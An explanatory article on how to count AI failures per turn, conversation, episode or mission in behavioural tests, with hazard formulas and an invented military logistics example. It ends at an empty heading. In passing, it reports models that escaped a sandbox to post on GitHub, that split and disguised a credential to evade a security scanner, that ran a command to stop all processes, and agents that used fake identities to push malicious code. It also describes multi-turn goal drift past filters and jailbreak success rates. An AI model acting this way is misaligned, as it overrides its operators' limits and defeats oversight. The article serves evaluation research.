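# Counting AI failures per turn, conversation, task or mission: the unit of analysis in tests of behaviour

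## What is counted when an AI system misbehaves

In tests of AI systems, the unit of analysis is what the tester counts: a single reply, a conversation, a completed task, or an operation that contains many tasks. The unit sets the denominator of the failure rate. Three failures in a hundred replies and three in a hundred operations both come to 3%, but one operation may contain thousands of replies.

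Testers of early language models, the programs that write the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rarely had to choose a unit for counting failures. They sent a prompt, read the response and graded it, so each test item had one response and one verdict. Developers now give language models tools for searching files, running code, sending messages and changing records. A model that uses such tools in a loop, acting and reading the result until it finishes a job, is called an agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, points out that agents alter their surroundings over many turns, so mistakes can compound. One job may involve hundreds of responses, and a tester who finds three bad ones must decide whether to report three failures or one.

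### Failures of disposition and failures of ability

A dispositional failure occurs when a system does something it should not, even though it could do otherwise. A failure of ability occurs when the system cannot do what the task requires, as when an assistant misreads a blurred scan and reports twelve fuel trucks instead of seventeen.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a dispositional case. The company had an internal model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions ask entrants to submit through GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment that should have blocked outside access, and then submitted its work on GitHub. Confusion over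 the conflicting instructions may explain part of this, but not the hour spent looking for a way past the barrier. Earlier models were less persistent, found no hole and gave up, so their clean record is weak evidence of what they would have done with more skill.

Researchers usually call what an AI system can do its "capability" and what it tends to do its "propensity", the informal definitions given in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026). *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do under pressure if they had dangerous tools, found that safety propensity was largely independent of general capability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists both capabilities and propensities as sources of risk. The law firm BCLP's summary of the code gives offensive hacking as an example of a capability and lawlessness as an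 example of a propensity.

A test has to be designed to separate a bad tendency from a lack of skill. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that can assign staff to tasks optimally but is biased by age or gender. When those factors are removed, it makes good allocations again, so the fault lies in the bias. A tester can make the same comparison by running a task with and without the feature that encourages the bad behaviour. The paper's own experiments also used easy questions, so that wrong answers would reflect tendency more than lack of skill.

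*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 656 cases from fields such as customer service, finance and healthcare. Some cases asked only whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. Others placed the agent in a working environment where the right course was to investigate and then leave everything unchanged. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, gave the correct verdict in 97.7% of the verdict-only cases and succeeded in 63.4% of the cases that called for investigation and restraint. The gap reflects both disposition and ability, in unknown proportions, because the two groups contained different cases and an agent could also fail the second group by stopping its investigation too early. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the agent knew better and acted anyway.

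Sometimes a system fails because nobody gave it the information or instructions it needed. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, separately count conversations that went wrong because a business never supplied the relevant fact. The military equivalent is an assistant that sends orders when nobody has told it not to. Before attributing a breach to the assistant's disposition, a tester should be able to point to the rule in its instructions, or explain why the assistant didn't need to be told.

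### Turns, conversations, episodes and missions

A turn is one model response, including any tool call it makes. An assistant that looks up a fuel stock and then drafts a request for more fuel has taken two turns.

A conversation consists of all the turns that a user and a model exchange in one session. An episode is one task that an agent works on, from assignment to end. Conversations and episodes often coincide, but they stop for different reasons. An officer might assign three tasks before closing the session, which makes one conversation and three episodes. A long task might continue for hours after the officer has left. Testers commonly execute the same episode several times, because a model's behaviour varies from one attempt to the next, and each execution is a run. (Anthropic's guide uses "task" and "trial" for roughly the same pair.)

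A mission is the whole operation for which a commander is responsible. It usually contains many episodes and sometimes several agents.

Terms vary across published work, and the same word can cover different amounts of activity. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, divided a business-analysis agent's activity into spans, traces, conversations and engagements. A span is a single model or tool call, a trace is all the activity in one turn, and an engagement covers one user's conversations and later behaviour over a set period. Their non-background turns contained 3.31 spans on average, so a "turn" in their data can include several model responses, each of which would count as a turn under the definition above. *Mind the Goal* (2025), which presents a method for grading workplace chatbots, divides conversations by the user's goals and counts a goal as met only if every turn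 towards it is free of errors. Comparing two failure rates "per turn" or "per task" therefore requires checking how much activity each term covers.

### Three jobs for a unit

A test uses units for three purposes, and the same span need not serve all of them.

The scoring unit is the span of transcript that a grader reads to decide whether a failure occurred. If the span is too short, the grader will miss some failures. Luo and Gao give the example of an agent that contradicts an earlier commitment, a defect that no single turn contains. OpenAI reports a more troubling case from a long-running model. A security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them while the program ran. A grader reading one action at a time might have found each step acceptable and passed them all. Some failures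 cannot be detected even from the full transcript. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer that it has booked a flight, and the grader has to check the airline's database to see whether the reservation exists.

The sampling unit is what the tester draws independently, and it determines how much evidence the test contains. In agent tests, it is usually the episode or the run. Turns within an episode share a task and a history, so forty turns from one episode provide less evidence than forty turns from forty episodes. Separate runs may not be fully independent either. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its hacking exercises had been acting on real people and organisations over the open internet.

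AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub. Agents in later runs found and used them, so the earlier run partly shaped the later ones.

The reporting unit is the denominator of the published rate. Lin and colleagues check every consequential action (a tool call that changes records or has some outside effect) but record one result per episode, so an episode counts as one failure whether the agent makes one unsupported change or five. *EpiBench* (2026), a test of research agents, reports both the share of episodes in which every turn was correct and the accuracy of individual turns.

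The units used for grading, sampling and reporting can all differ within one test. A grader might read single turns to see whether an assistant sent a message, the tester might sample whole episodes, and the headquarters that commissioned the work might want a figure per mission. This is fine as long as the person who writes the report knows that the per-mission figure has to be calculated from the grader's findings on single turns.

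### Rates, probabilities and exposure

A failure rate is the number of failures observed in a test divided by the number of units, such as turns or episodes. Testers use it to estimate the probability that a future turn or episode will contain a failure. This works only to the extent that future use resembles the test.

Exposure is the amount of activity in which a failure could have occurred. Testers measure it in turns, tool calls, hours or tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. If one assistant has no failures in a hundred turns and another has none in a hundred thousand, only the longer record gives much evidence about rare failures. If an assistant cannot send messages during half of a test, that half adds nothing to its exposure to the risk of sending one, because the failure could not have occurred then.

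One reason a system can pass a test and fail in service is that the test uses far fewer queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, sampled many responses to the same query and measured how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. Many queries had a nonzero chance below 1% of producing it, including some that the model refused on most attempts. Test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day.

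The choice of unit changes the failure rate even when the failures stay the same. Ren and Ahn's records cover 8,537 turns in 4,393 sessions by 1,136 users. Their agent failed to deliver an answer in 3.6% of turns (about 307), and at least one such failure occurred in 5.6% of sessions (about 246) and affected 10.3% of users (about 117). The same counting applies when an agent breaks a rule instead of failing to answer. The rate per session stayed fairly close to the rate per turn because sessions averaged fewer than two turns. The gap can be much wider for agents that work through long tasks.

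AISI's exercise shows the same problem with failures that appear dispositional. Across 122 runs, AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to use fake identities to slip malicious code into a public software project. The 19 actions came from 10 runs, about 8% of all runs, and AISI writes that they "clustered into a few connected behaviours". The rate also differed between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, which by subtraction fell in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages don't transfer to ordinary use, because AISI had opened internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, and some runs had a faulty prompt that made the task seem impossible within its proper scope.

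### A logistics assistant and its test log

An invented example allows the same comparison with round numbers. A military headquarters uses an AI assistant to prepare supply orders. Its instructions explicitly allow it to look up stocks, check routes and draft orders, but not to send them. An officer reads each draft and decides whether to send it. If the assistant sends an order itself, that is a failure, even if the order was sensible.

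Each episode lasts 40 turns and covers one supply task. A mission contains 50 episodes, or 2,000 turns. Before deployment, a test team runs 500 episodes, or 20,000 turns, and a grader marks every turn in which the assistant sent an order. The grader marks 30 turns, three in each of 10 episodes. In the other 490 episodes the assistant left its orders unsent, so it was evidently able to follow the rule, and the 30 breaches count as dispositional.

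| Unit | Length | Number in the log | Number with a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | One response | 20,000 | 30 | 0.15% |
| Episode | 40 turns | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Mission | 50 episodes | None tested as a whole | Not observed | Not observed |

Both percentages are correct. One turn in about 667 contained a forbidden order, and so did one episode in 50. A supplier could report 0.15% and a critic 2% from the same log, and readers would form different impressions of the assistant depending on which figure they saw. The episode rate is about 13 times the turn rate, and this ratio depends on both the length of the episodes and how the failing turns cluster within them.

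The commander is responsible for the whole operation, rather than a single turn or episode. The operation will involve 50 supply tasks, and one order sent without approval could put fuel or ammunition in the wrong place. The test team ran enough episodes to fill ten missions but never observed a whole mission, so any figure for a mission has to be calculated. Headquarters must first decide which rate the commander needs: the share of responses that break the rule, the share of tasks in which the assistant breaks it, or the chance that the assistant breaks it at least once during the mission.

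## Choosing between turns, conversations, episodes and missions

A tester can settle most of the choice by answering four questions before the test begins:

1. What decision will the number serve?
2. What is the shortest span of activity in which someone can recognise the failure?
3. Does one failure end the matter, or do repeats add harm?
4. Where can a human step in?

The unit used to report results depends on the decision they will inform. The scoring unit must be long enough for a failure to be recognised. If repeated failures add harm, the tester counts every failure; otherwise, the tester counts the units that contain at least one. The points where a human can step in show how much the system can do before anyone can stop it.

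The tester should write the answers down before seeing any results, because someone who picks the unit afterwards can pick the more convenient number.

### What decision will the number serve?

A developer uses a failure rate to find and fix faults. A buyer wants to know whether the system does its assigned work without breaking the rules, and a commander wants to know what could go wrong in a particular operation. A failure rate that suits one of them may be of little use to the others. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measurements of a module may not correlate with how a military AI system performs in operation.

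The US Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.100* (2024), a manual on test planning, requires each test strategy to list the coming programme decisions and show which test events and data will inform them. The strategy also gives the scope of each event, for example as a length of time or a number of runs. *Mission Focused Evaluation*, guidance from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), defines a system's effectiveness by whether it helps representative operators accomplish their mission in the intended environment. By that standard, a failure rate per turn is an intermediate result, useful if testers can convert it into a statement about missions.

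One test can inform several decisions. The tester can calculate a rate for each decision from the same log, as long as they label each rate with its unit.

### What is the shortest span in which the failure can be recognised?

If the logistics assistant sends an order, the grader needs only that turn and the rule, because the tool call is in that turn. To identify a false statement to the officer, the grader also has to check what the assistant found earlier, perhaps thirty turns back. Other failures can be seen only in a sequence of steps, as with OpenAI's long-running model, where each step could look acceptable by itself.

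Many safety controls for AI assistants work on single actions, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. In its July 2026 account, OpenAI explains that its pre-release tests missed the behaviour, which was discovered during limited use inside the company. The company suspended access and built a monitor that follows the whole session, looking for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary.

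To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The account is good evidence that such failures happen, but it is almost no evidence of how often, because it includes no counts and a replayed model does not always repeat its original behaviour.

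In *Why Single-Turn Safety Benchmarks Systematically Underestimate Agentic Risk*, the software developer yingchen-coding describes a prototype agent that got near-perfect scores on tests of single replies. In a longer planning task, its first two steps were harmless clarifications. By the fourth step it had accepted a reworded goal that broke its policy, although no single message would have set off a safety filter. This is one person's anecdote about an unnamed system, but it fits OpenAI's experience.

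A tester who doesn't yet know what failures to expect should therefore start by scoring whole episodes, then move to shorter spans if the failures are visible in them. The tester needs to check the agent's steps as well as the end result, because an agent can reach a correct answer in a way its user would have forbidden. Longer spans take more work to grade, and graders can lose track of long transcripts, so the span should be no longer than needed to see the failure.

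OpenAI concluded that a test should be as long as real sessions. If a failure takes 200 turns to develop, a 40-turn test cannot capture it, whichever scoring unit the grader uses.

### Does one failure end the matter, or do repeats add harm?

If an assistant discloses a convoy's route to an outsider, disclosing it again to the same person an hour later adds little harm, so the useful count is the number of episodes with at least one disclosure. Unauthorised fuel orders are different, because each one may send another truck to the wrong place. The headquarters' log contains 30 such orders in 10 episodes, and both numbers matter if every order moves fuel.

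The choice of count also depends on what would happen after a first failure in service. If an officer would take the assistant off the job as soon as it sent an order, the second and third orders in each failing test episode occurred only because the test let the assistant continue. Counting first failures then gives a better estimate of failures in service, though developers can still learn from the repeats that the assistant doesn't correct itself.

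The test team has to decide in advance whether a run continues after a breach. Stopping every run at the first breach saves money, but the team then can't find out whether breaches come singly or in bursts. I would let runs continue wherever the test environment makes that harmless, since the team can still leave the later breaches out of its analysis.

### Where can a human step in?

An officer who approves every action can stop the assistant after any turn, but one who reads the result at the end of each task can stop it only between episodes. A headquarters that reviews the logs after the operation can only learn from them. The longer the time between checkpoints, the more can go wrong before anyone can react. Counting failures per unit of analysis directly measures what goes wrong in that time if each unit ends at a real checkpoint.

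Checkpoints can also be automatic. OpenAI's monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the model continue if the alarm was false. A system with such a monitor runs uninterrupted for shorter stretches than the length of its tasks, but only if the monitor detects the failure and the user responds sensibly. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems, tells testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent bad outcomes.

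A test should count attempts separately from completed harm. In one incident that OpenAI's new safeguards missed, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out and nothing was lost, but the model had still done something it shouldn't have. Attempts are the better measure of a model's disposition, but a commander also needs to know how many attempts get past the checkpoints.

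### The case for turns and conversations

Turns are numerous and take little effort to assess. A developer can go straight to a marked turn, read what came before it and try the same situation again with different instructions. Counting by turn also lets developers compare parts of a task, such as looking up stocks and drafting orders.

The memo by yingchen-coding defends single-turn tests on similar grounds. It gives no source for its claim that multi-turn tests cost five to ten times as much per sample. It also points out that small early differences in a long run can lead to large ones later, which makes results harder to reproduce. The memo treats single-turn tests as a minimum standard because a model that fails them will certainly fail longer ones. This doesn't follow, since the prompt that caused the failure may never arise in the longer task. Still, a quick test of single replies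 is a sensible way to find obvious faults before starting long runs.

Testing isolated turns differs from counting turns within long episodes, because later turns in an episode have a history. The fortieth turn of a supply task, for example, follows thirty-nine others. A failure rate from isolated prompts may therefore not apply to long tasks at all.

Counting turns within episodes has its own weakness, because harmless activity dilutes the rate. Suppose a new version of the logistics assistant takes 80 turns per task instead of 40, and sends the same 30 unauthorised orders in 500 tasks. Its rate per turn falls from 0.15% to 0.075%, although the headquarters is no safer. A more efficient version that sent the same 30 orders but needed only 20 turns per task would look twice as bad as the original.

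The conversation is a suitable unit for counting failures in assistants that people talk to. It includes the user's corrections and the assistant's promises, so a grader can see whether the assistant kept its word or gave in under pressure. Users also tend to remember and complain about whole conversations, and chat services already store records by session.

The failure rate per conversation depends on where users choose to end each conversation. If the assistant breaks the rule once in three tasks, an officer who handles all three in a single session sees a failure rate of one in one, while an officer who opens a new session for each task sees one in three. Conversations are also a poor unit for agents that keep working after the user has left.

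### The case for episodes and missions

A tester can run an episode repeatedly from the same starting point. People assign work by the task, so they can use the failure rate per task to decide what to delegate. For instance, they might let the assistant prepare routine fuel orders but leave ammunition orders to human staff.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a similar approach, which it calls task-based certification. Testers certify a system only for tasks on which it has proved trustworthy, much as human operators qualify step by step. According to the guidebook, realistic scenarios take time and resources to build, and judging performance on complex decisions can be subjective.

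A rate per episode hides repeated breaches. It also gives a 10-turn task the same weight as a 400-turn task, so it depends on the mix of tasks in the test. And it leaves out what happens between episodes, such as one task leaving a faulty record that the next relies on.

Missions include those connections. The same guidebook describes mission-based testing as the final check on whether a system is ready. In these tests, the system works alongside people, other equipment and simulated threats. The mission is the only one of the four units in which testers can see two agents, each behaving well on its own, order the same trucks to different depots.

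Mission tests are expensive and slow to arrange, so a test team might manage only a handful, and the guidebook warns that simulated threats may be incomplete. Five missions without a failure would be reassuring about gross faults, but they could easily miss a failure that occurs in one mission out of twenty. A failed mission is also hard to diagnose, since the assistant, the officer or a broken radio link could be responsible. For most tests, the practical course is to run many episodes and a few whole missions, using the missions to look for problems that cannot occur within a single episode.

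### Rates per demand, per hour and per flight

Safety engineers faced a similar choice long before language models. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when pressure in a tank rises too high. A demand is an event that requires the system to act. *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, summarises the standard's three modes of operation. Demands come less than once a year in low-demand mode and more than once a year in high-demand mode. In continuous mode, they are always present as part of normal operation. A 2025 note from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology gives the same three modes for IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industries.

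The denominator depends on the function's mode of operation. The testing and certification company Intertek (2026) explains that engineers rate a low-demand function by its average probability of dangerous failure on demand, and a high-demand or continuous function by its average frequency of dangerous failure per hour.

Calculating risk requires both the probability of failure per demand and the frequency of demands. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* works backwards from the tolerable rate of accidents to the required reliability. If one accident in 1,000 years is tolerable and pressure rises too high once in 10 years, the shutdown system can fail on no more than one demand in 100.

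The *Functional Safety Podcast*, from the engineering consultancy Kenexis, calls the dividing line of one demand a year technically wrong and argues that the frequency of testing should decide the mode. A yearly threshold would be meaningless anyway for an agent that acts every few seconds. The useful part of the standard is its distinction between rules that matter at identifiable moments and rules that apply all the time.

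The rule against sending orders matters mainly when the logistics assistant has a finished draft. If each of the 500 test tasks produced four drafts, there would be 2,000 drafts in the log, and the 30 breaches would give a rate of 1.5% per draft. That rate doesn't fall when the assistant spends extra turns checking routes. A rule against misleading the officer applies in every response, so a rate per turn or per hour suits it better.

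Aviation measures accidents both per flight hour and per departure. If one airline flies 10,000 one-hour flights, another flies 1,000 ten-hour flights, and each has one accident, their hourly rates are equal, but the second airline's rate per departure is ten times as high. The rate per departure is the fairer comparison if most of the danger is in takeoff and landing, and the hourly rate is fairer if the danger builds up steadily in the air. Similarly, if an agent's breaches cluster around the end of a task, a rate per task is a fairer comparison than a rate per turn.

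Any borrowed rate should be used with caution. A single number per demand or per hour suits equipment whose risk stays roughly constant, but OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs.

### Mission reliability in defence testing

Mission reliability is the probability that a system completes a mission of stated length and conditions without a failure that prevents it from doing its essential work. The US Navy calls such a failure an operational mission failure. The *Operational Suitability Evaluation Handbook* (2022) from OPTEVFOR, the Navy's operational test organisation, defines it as a failure in a mission-critical subsystem that leaves the whole system unable to carry out its mission. Testers observe the effect first and decide later how to score it.

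The score depends on the mission and on what other equipment is available. The handbook's sample ship has two main diesel engines and needs only one, so the mission can continue if one fails. Its gun matters for fighting other ships but not for clearing mines.

This approach needs care when the failure is dispositional. An unauthorised order for printer paper would not end any mission, while the same breach involving ammunition might. The disposition may be the same in both cases, and which one occurs depends partly on the task the assistant was given. A test team should record every breach and separately mark those serious enough to end a mission.

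The handbook also sorts equipment into classes by how the Navy uses it. Networks run continuously, radars run intermittently, torpedo launchers operate on demand, and missiles are used once. The class determines which reliability formula testers apply. An AI staff assistant could belong to more than one class if, for example, it monitors stock levels all day and drafts orders when an officer asks.

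Testers can derive requirements for the parts of a mission from requirements for the whole. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, from DAU, the Pentagon's training university for procurement staff, says that test plans should explain how top-level reliability requirements translate into requirements for components, which may include software. A headquarters could likewise decide what chance of an unauthorised order it will accept per mission, then work out the limit this implies for each supply task.

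Current American guidance on testing AI gives little direct help with language-model assistants. Manual 5000.101 tells testers to measure how often a system performs unintended tasks, but does not specify whether to count per turn, conversation, task or mission. It also excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures mature. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) leaves the testing of generative AI to future editions. The guidebook on autonomous systems excludes business systems and decision aids that don't physically act, so its task-based certification can be applied to a staff assistant only by analogy.

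In its AI strategy, the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) plans to give its three million civilian and military staff access to leading American models and to deploy agents in its office workflows. For now, testers of those agents will have to choose and defend their own units of analysis.

### Choosing a clock for exposure

A rate per unit of exposure needs a measure of exposure, such as turns or hours. Military testers already distinguish several kinds of time. The Navy handbook separates the time a system spends working under load from time on standby, time switched off and total calendar time. Testers learn little about how a radar fails in use if it sat idle for most of the test, and the same applies to an assistant that spent the night waiting for an officer's reply.

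Agents' failures are usually counted per turn because every log records turns, but the amount of work in a turn varies between systems. An assistant that looks up four stocks in one turn does the same work as one that takes four turns, so if both commit the same number of breaches, the first will have a higher rate per turn.

Tool calls follow actions more closely. The logistics assistant cannot send an order without one, so tool calls are a good unit for measuring how often unauthorised acts occur, and calls that could change something are a better one. Misleading statements need no tool, so tool calls are no use for counting them.

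Tokens largely determine what a test costs, but they are a poor basis for comparing models. Different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a model that writes longer reasoning before each action will have a lower failure rate per million tokens even if it behaves no better.

Counting failures per hour of wall-clock time, the time a supervisor experiences, helps a headquarters decide how often someone should check on the assistant. But the rate depends on the speed of the computers. Suppose the 500 test tasks took 250 hours in total and ten episodes failed. That is 4 failing episodes per 100 hours. Faster hardware that halved the running time would raise the rate to 8 per 100 hours, even though the assistant did exactly the same things.

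Human working time is the time a competent person would need for the same tasks. If a supply officer would take two hours per task, the test covered 1,000 hours of human work and produced one failing episode per 100 hours. New hardware or wordier reasoning does not change that rate, so it is useful for comparing different assistants on different jobs. But someone has to estimate the two hours, and such estimates are often wrong.

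The best unit for counting a given failure is one that occurs each time the system has an opportunity to commit it. For unauthorised orders, that is the finished draft or, failing that, the tool call. Recording counts of the other units as well takes almost no extra work and lets a later reader recalculate the rate.

### The logistics assistant and its three users

A developer, an acceptance tester and a commander are waiting for results on the headquarters' assistant from the same 500 episodes. They answer the four questions differently.

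| Question | Developer | Acceptance tester | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | What to change in the model, its instructions or its tools | Whether to accept the assistant for supply tasks | Whether to use it in the operation, and under what supervision |
| Shortest span that reveals the failure | One turn | One turn | One turn |
| One failure or repeats | Every breach, with the first in each episode marked | One breach fails the episode | Repeats add harm, because each order may move supplies |
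| Where a human can step in | Between versions | At the review of each draft, which the breach bypasses | At the depot that receives the order |
| Reporting unit | Turn or finished draft | Episode | Mission |

The developer should read all ten failing episodes, beginning with the turns just before the first breach in each, because the second and third orders may result from the first. A failure rate per finished draft will then show whether a change to the instructions has helped, even if the new version takes more turns to do the same work.

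The acceptance tester's result is the episode rate of 2%. The officer's review does not protect against this failure, because an assistant that sends its own orders skips the review. The tester can accept the assistant, reject it, or accept it on condition that the developer removes its access to the sending tool. Removing access would make the failure impossible without changing the assistant's disposition.

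The harm from a breach depends on whether depot staff confirm every order with an officer before loading trucks. If they do, the only consequence is a phone call, but if they load at once, the breach could leave a unit without fuel. At the rates seen in the test, a mission of 50 tasks would produce three unauthorised orders on average, but the orders came in groups of three, so some missions would have several and others none. The commander also needs to know the probability that at least one unauthorised order goes out during the mission. Multiplying the 2% episode rate by 50 tasks gives 100%, which cannot be right, because some missions would pass without a breach.

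## Converting a failure rate from one unit to another

The chance of at least one unauthorised order in a mission is one minus the chance that there are none.

### From one turn to a whole mission

Suppose that an assistant has the same probability h of a first failure at every turn, provided it has not failed already. Statisticians call h the hazard. The assistant gets through one turn cleanly with probability 1 − h, two turns with probability (1 − h) × (1 − h), and L turns with probability (1 − h)^L. The probability of at least one failure in L turns is therefore:

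1 − (1 − h)^L

If h is the headquarters' raw rate of 0.15% per turn, the formula predicts a breach in 5.8% of 40-turn episodes and 95% of 2,000-turn missions. But only 2% of the test episodes contained a breach. If we start from that episode rate and assume that episodes are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a mission of 50 episodes is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%.

From the same log, the commander could thus be told that 95% or 64% of missions will include at least one unauthorised order. Both calculations imply an average of three such orders per mission. If the orders occurred singly and at random, only about 5% of missions would have none. In the test, however, they came in threes, with each group in a single episode. That makes an average of one failing episode per mission, and about 36% of missions have none. The 64% is the better estimate, though it would change if a breach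 in one episode made breaches in later episodes of the same mission more likely.

### First failures and repeats

The 95% is too high because the formula requires the probability of a first failure, while the raw rate also includes the second and third orders in each failing episode. The test team can correct this by counting only the first breach in each episode and dropping the turns after it, when a first failure is no longer possible. If the first breaches came halfway through their episodes on average, this leaves 10 breaches in 19,800 turns, or about 0.05% per turn. That rate gives 2% over 40 turns and 64% over 2,000 turns, so the turn and episode figures now agree.

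Their agreement is not evidence that the hazard is constant, because the team calculated the turn rate from the same ten failing episodes, so the formula had to return 2% at 40 turns. It makes a real prediction only for tasks of other lengths, such as a 4% failure rate at 80 turns.

The repeats still matter for estimating harm. Multiplying the raw 0.15% by the number of turns gives the right average number of orders, however the breaches cluster, as long as turns in the mission resemble turns in the test.

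The formula can also convert a limit per mission into a limit per episode. Suppose headquarters will accept a 5% chance of an unauthorised order per mission. Each of the 50 episodes must have a risk below 1 − 0.95^(1/50), or about 0.1%, which is one episode in 975. The assistant's rate of 2% per episode is about 20 times that limit.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant-hazard model to agents' success on software and research tasks. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-day jobs would complete a quarter of its two-day jobs. The predicted chance of completing an hour's work is also the same whether the work is treated as one task or as six ten-minute tasks that must all succeed. Ord later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes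 On*, that agents probably don't have a constant hazard, and that the model is too pessimistic about long tasks and too optimistic about short ones.

### When turns carry different risks

A supply task contains many turns in which the assistant has nothing to send. If h_t is the hazard at turn t, the probability of at least one failure in the episode is one minus the product of the chances of getting through each turn:

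1 − (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_L)

The probability of at least one failure is 1 − ∏(1 − h_t), where the hazard h_t is the probability that the assistant fails at step t given that it has not failed earlier. Because each hazard is conditional on no earlier failure, the formula is exact for any pattern of risk.

Suppose each supply task produces four finished drafts, and the hazard is 0.5% at each of those four turns and zero at the other 36. The episode risk is 1 − 0.995^4, or about 2%, the same as with a hazard of 0.05% at every turn. Now suppose a new version of the assistant spends 40 more turns checking routes. With a constant hazard, the episode risk would rise to about 4%, but with the hazard confined to the four drafts it would stay at about 2%, because the extra turns offer no opportunity to send an order.

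Adding up the hazards gives an upper limit on the risk. The limit is close to the true risk when the total is small. For example, four hazards of 0.5% add up to 2%, and the true risk is 1.985%. The limit becomes useless as the total approaches 100%.

### When a few conversations carry most of the risk

Consider two chat services. In the first, every conversation has a 0.1% hazard at each turn. In the second, 1% of conversations have a 10% hazard at each turn, perhaps because the user is hostile, and the other 99% have none. A tester who samples only opening turns will find a failure rate of 0.1% in both services. The risk of at least one failure in a longer conversation is very different:

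| Length of conversation | Every conversation at 0.1% per turn | 1% of conversations at 10% per turn, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 turns | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| 40 turns | 3.9% | 0.99% |
| 200 turns | 18% | 1.0% |

Only one conversation in a hundred can fail in the second service, and nearly all of those have failed by turn 40. In the first service, every conversation can still fail at each new turn, so the chance that a conversation has failed keeps growing with its length.

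Counting repeated failures would hide the difference between the two services. If conversations continued after a failure and the risky ones kept failing at the same rate, both services would have failures in 0.1% of all turns. The second service would have about 20 failures in each risky conversation.

The reason lies in the shape of the formula. As h increases, 1 − (1 − h)^L rises steeply and then flattens, because a conversation that is almost certain to fail cannot get much worse. For a curve of this shape, averaging the results for different hazards never gives more than the result for the average hazard. This is a case of Jensen's inequality:

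average of [1 − (1 − h)^L] ≤ 1 − (1 − average h)^L

The two sides are equal only if L is 1 or every conversation has the same hazard.

Anyone who uses an average turn rate to predict failures in long conversations will therefore tend to overstate the risk. Predicting from long conversations to short ones tends to understate it, which is more dangerous. Suppose a tester of the second service runs 200-turn conversations, finds a 1% failure rate and assumes a constant hazard. The formula then predicts failures in 0.05% of 10-turn conversations. The true figure is 0.65%, or 13 times as high.

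The product formula remains exact if the tester estimates the hazard at each turn separately, using only conversations that have not yet failed. In the second service, this hazard falls from 0.1% at the first turn to about 0.035% at the eleventh. It falls because many of the risky conversations have already failed and are no longer counted, not because any conversation has become safer. Ord notes that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same decline even if each task had a constant hazard.

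The error is large in Ren and Ahn's records. Their users averaged about 7.5 turns each, so if the hazard were constant at the 3.6% turn rate, 24% of users would have met at least one failure, but only 10.3% did. The gap arises partly because failures were concentrated among certain users, and partly from using an average number of turns, since the predicted share rises more slowly as L increases. A tester with the full records should apply the formula to each user's actual number of turns and average the results.

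Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed many jailbreak attempts at each of 159 harmful requests from a public test set. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. For any single request, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeded followed 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance per attempt. For most of the models, the average across all requests approached 100% much more slowly, because the risk varied between requests and some had a very small p. The attempts were separate, so the data don't show what happens when a user keeps pressing within one conversation.

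They propose estimating how p varies between requests and averaging the formula over that spread. Someone testing agents can do the same, but has to run each task several times, because one run per task gives only the average failure rate, not the spread.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a threat model with unequal risk, in which a stated fraction of a service's users is hostile. It estimates the probability of a violation per turn across all users. Anyone converting that figure into a rate per conversation would still need to know the fraction of users who are hostile.

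The commander faces the same problem with the mix of tasks. Suppose that 50 of the 500 test tasks were urgent and that all ten failures came from these, so the failure rate for urgent tasks was 20%. If every mission includes five urgent tasks, the risk per mission is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If one mission in five contains 25 urgent tasks and the others contain none, at least one failure is almost certain in that mission, but the average risk across missions is only 20%. That average is of little use to a commander who knows which kind of mission is coming. Unequal risk within a mission raises the figure slightly, while unequal risk between missions can lower it a lot.

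### Fifteen conversations counted two ways

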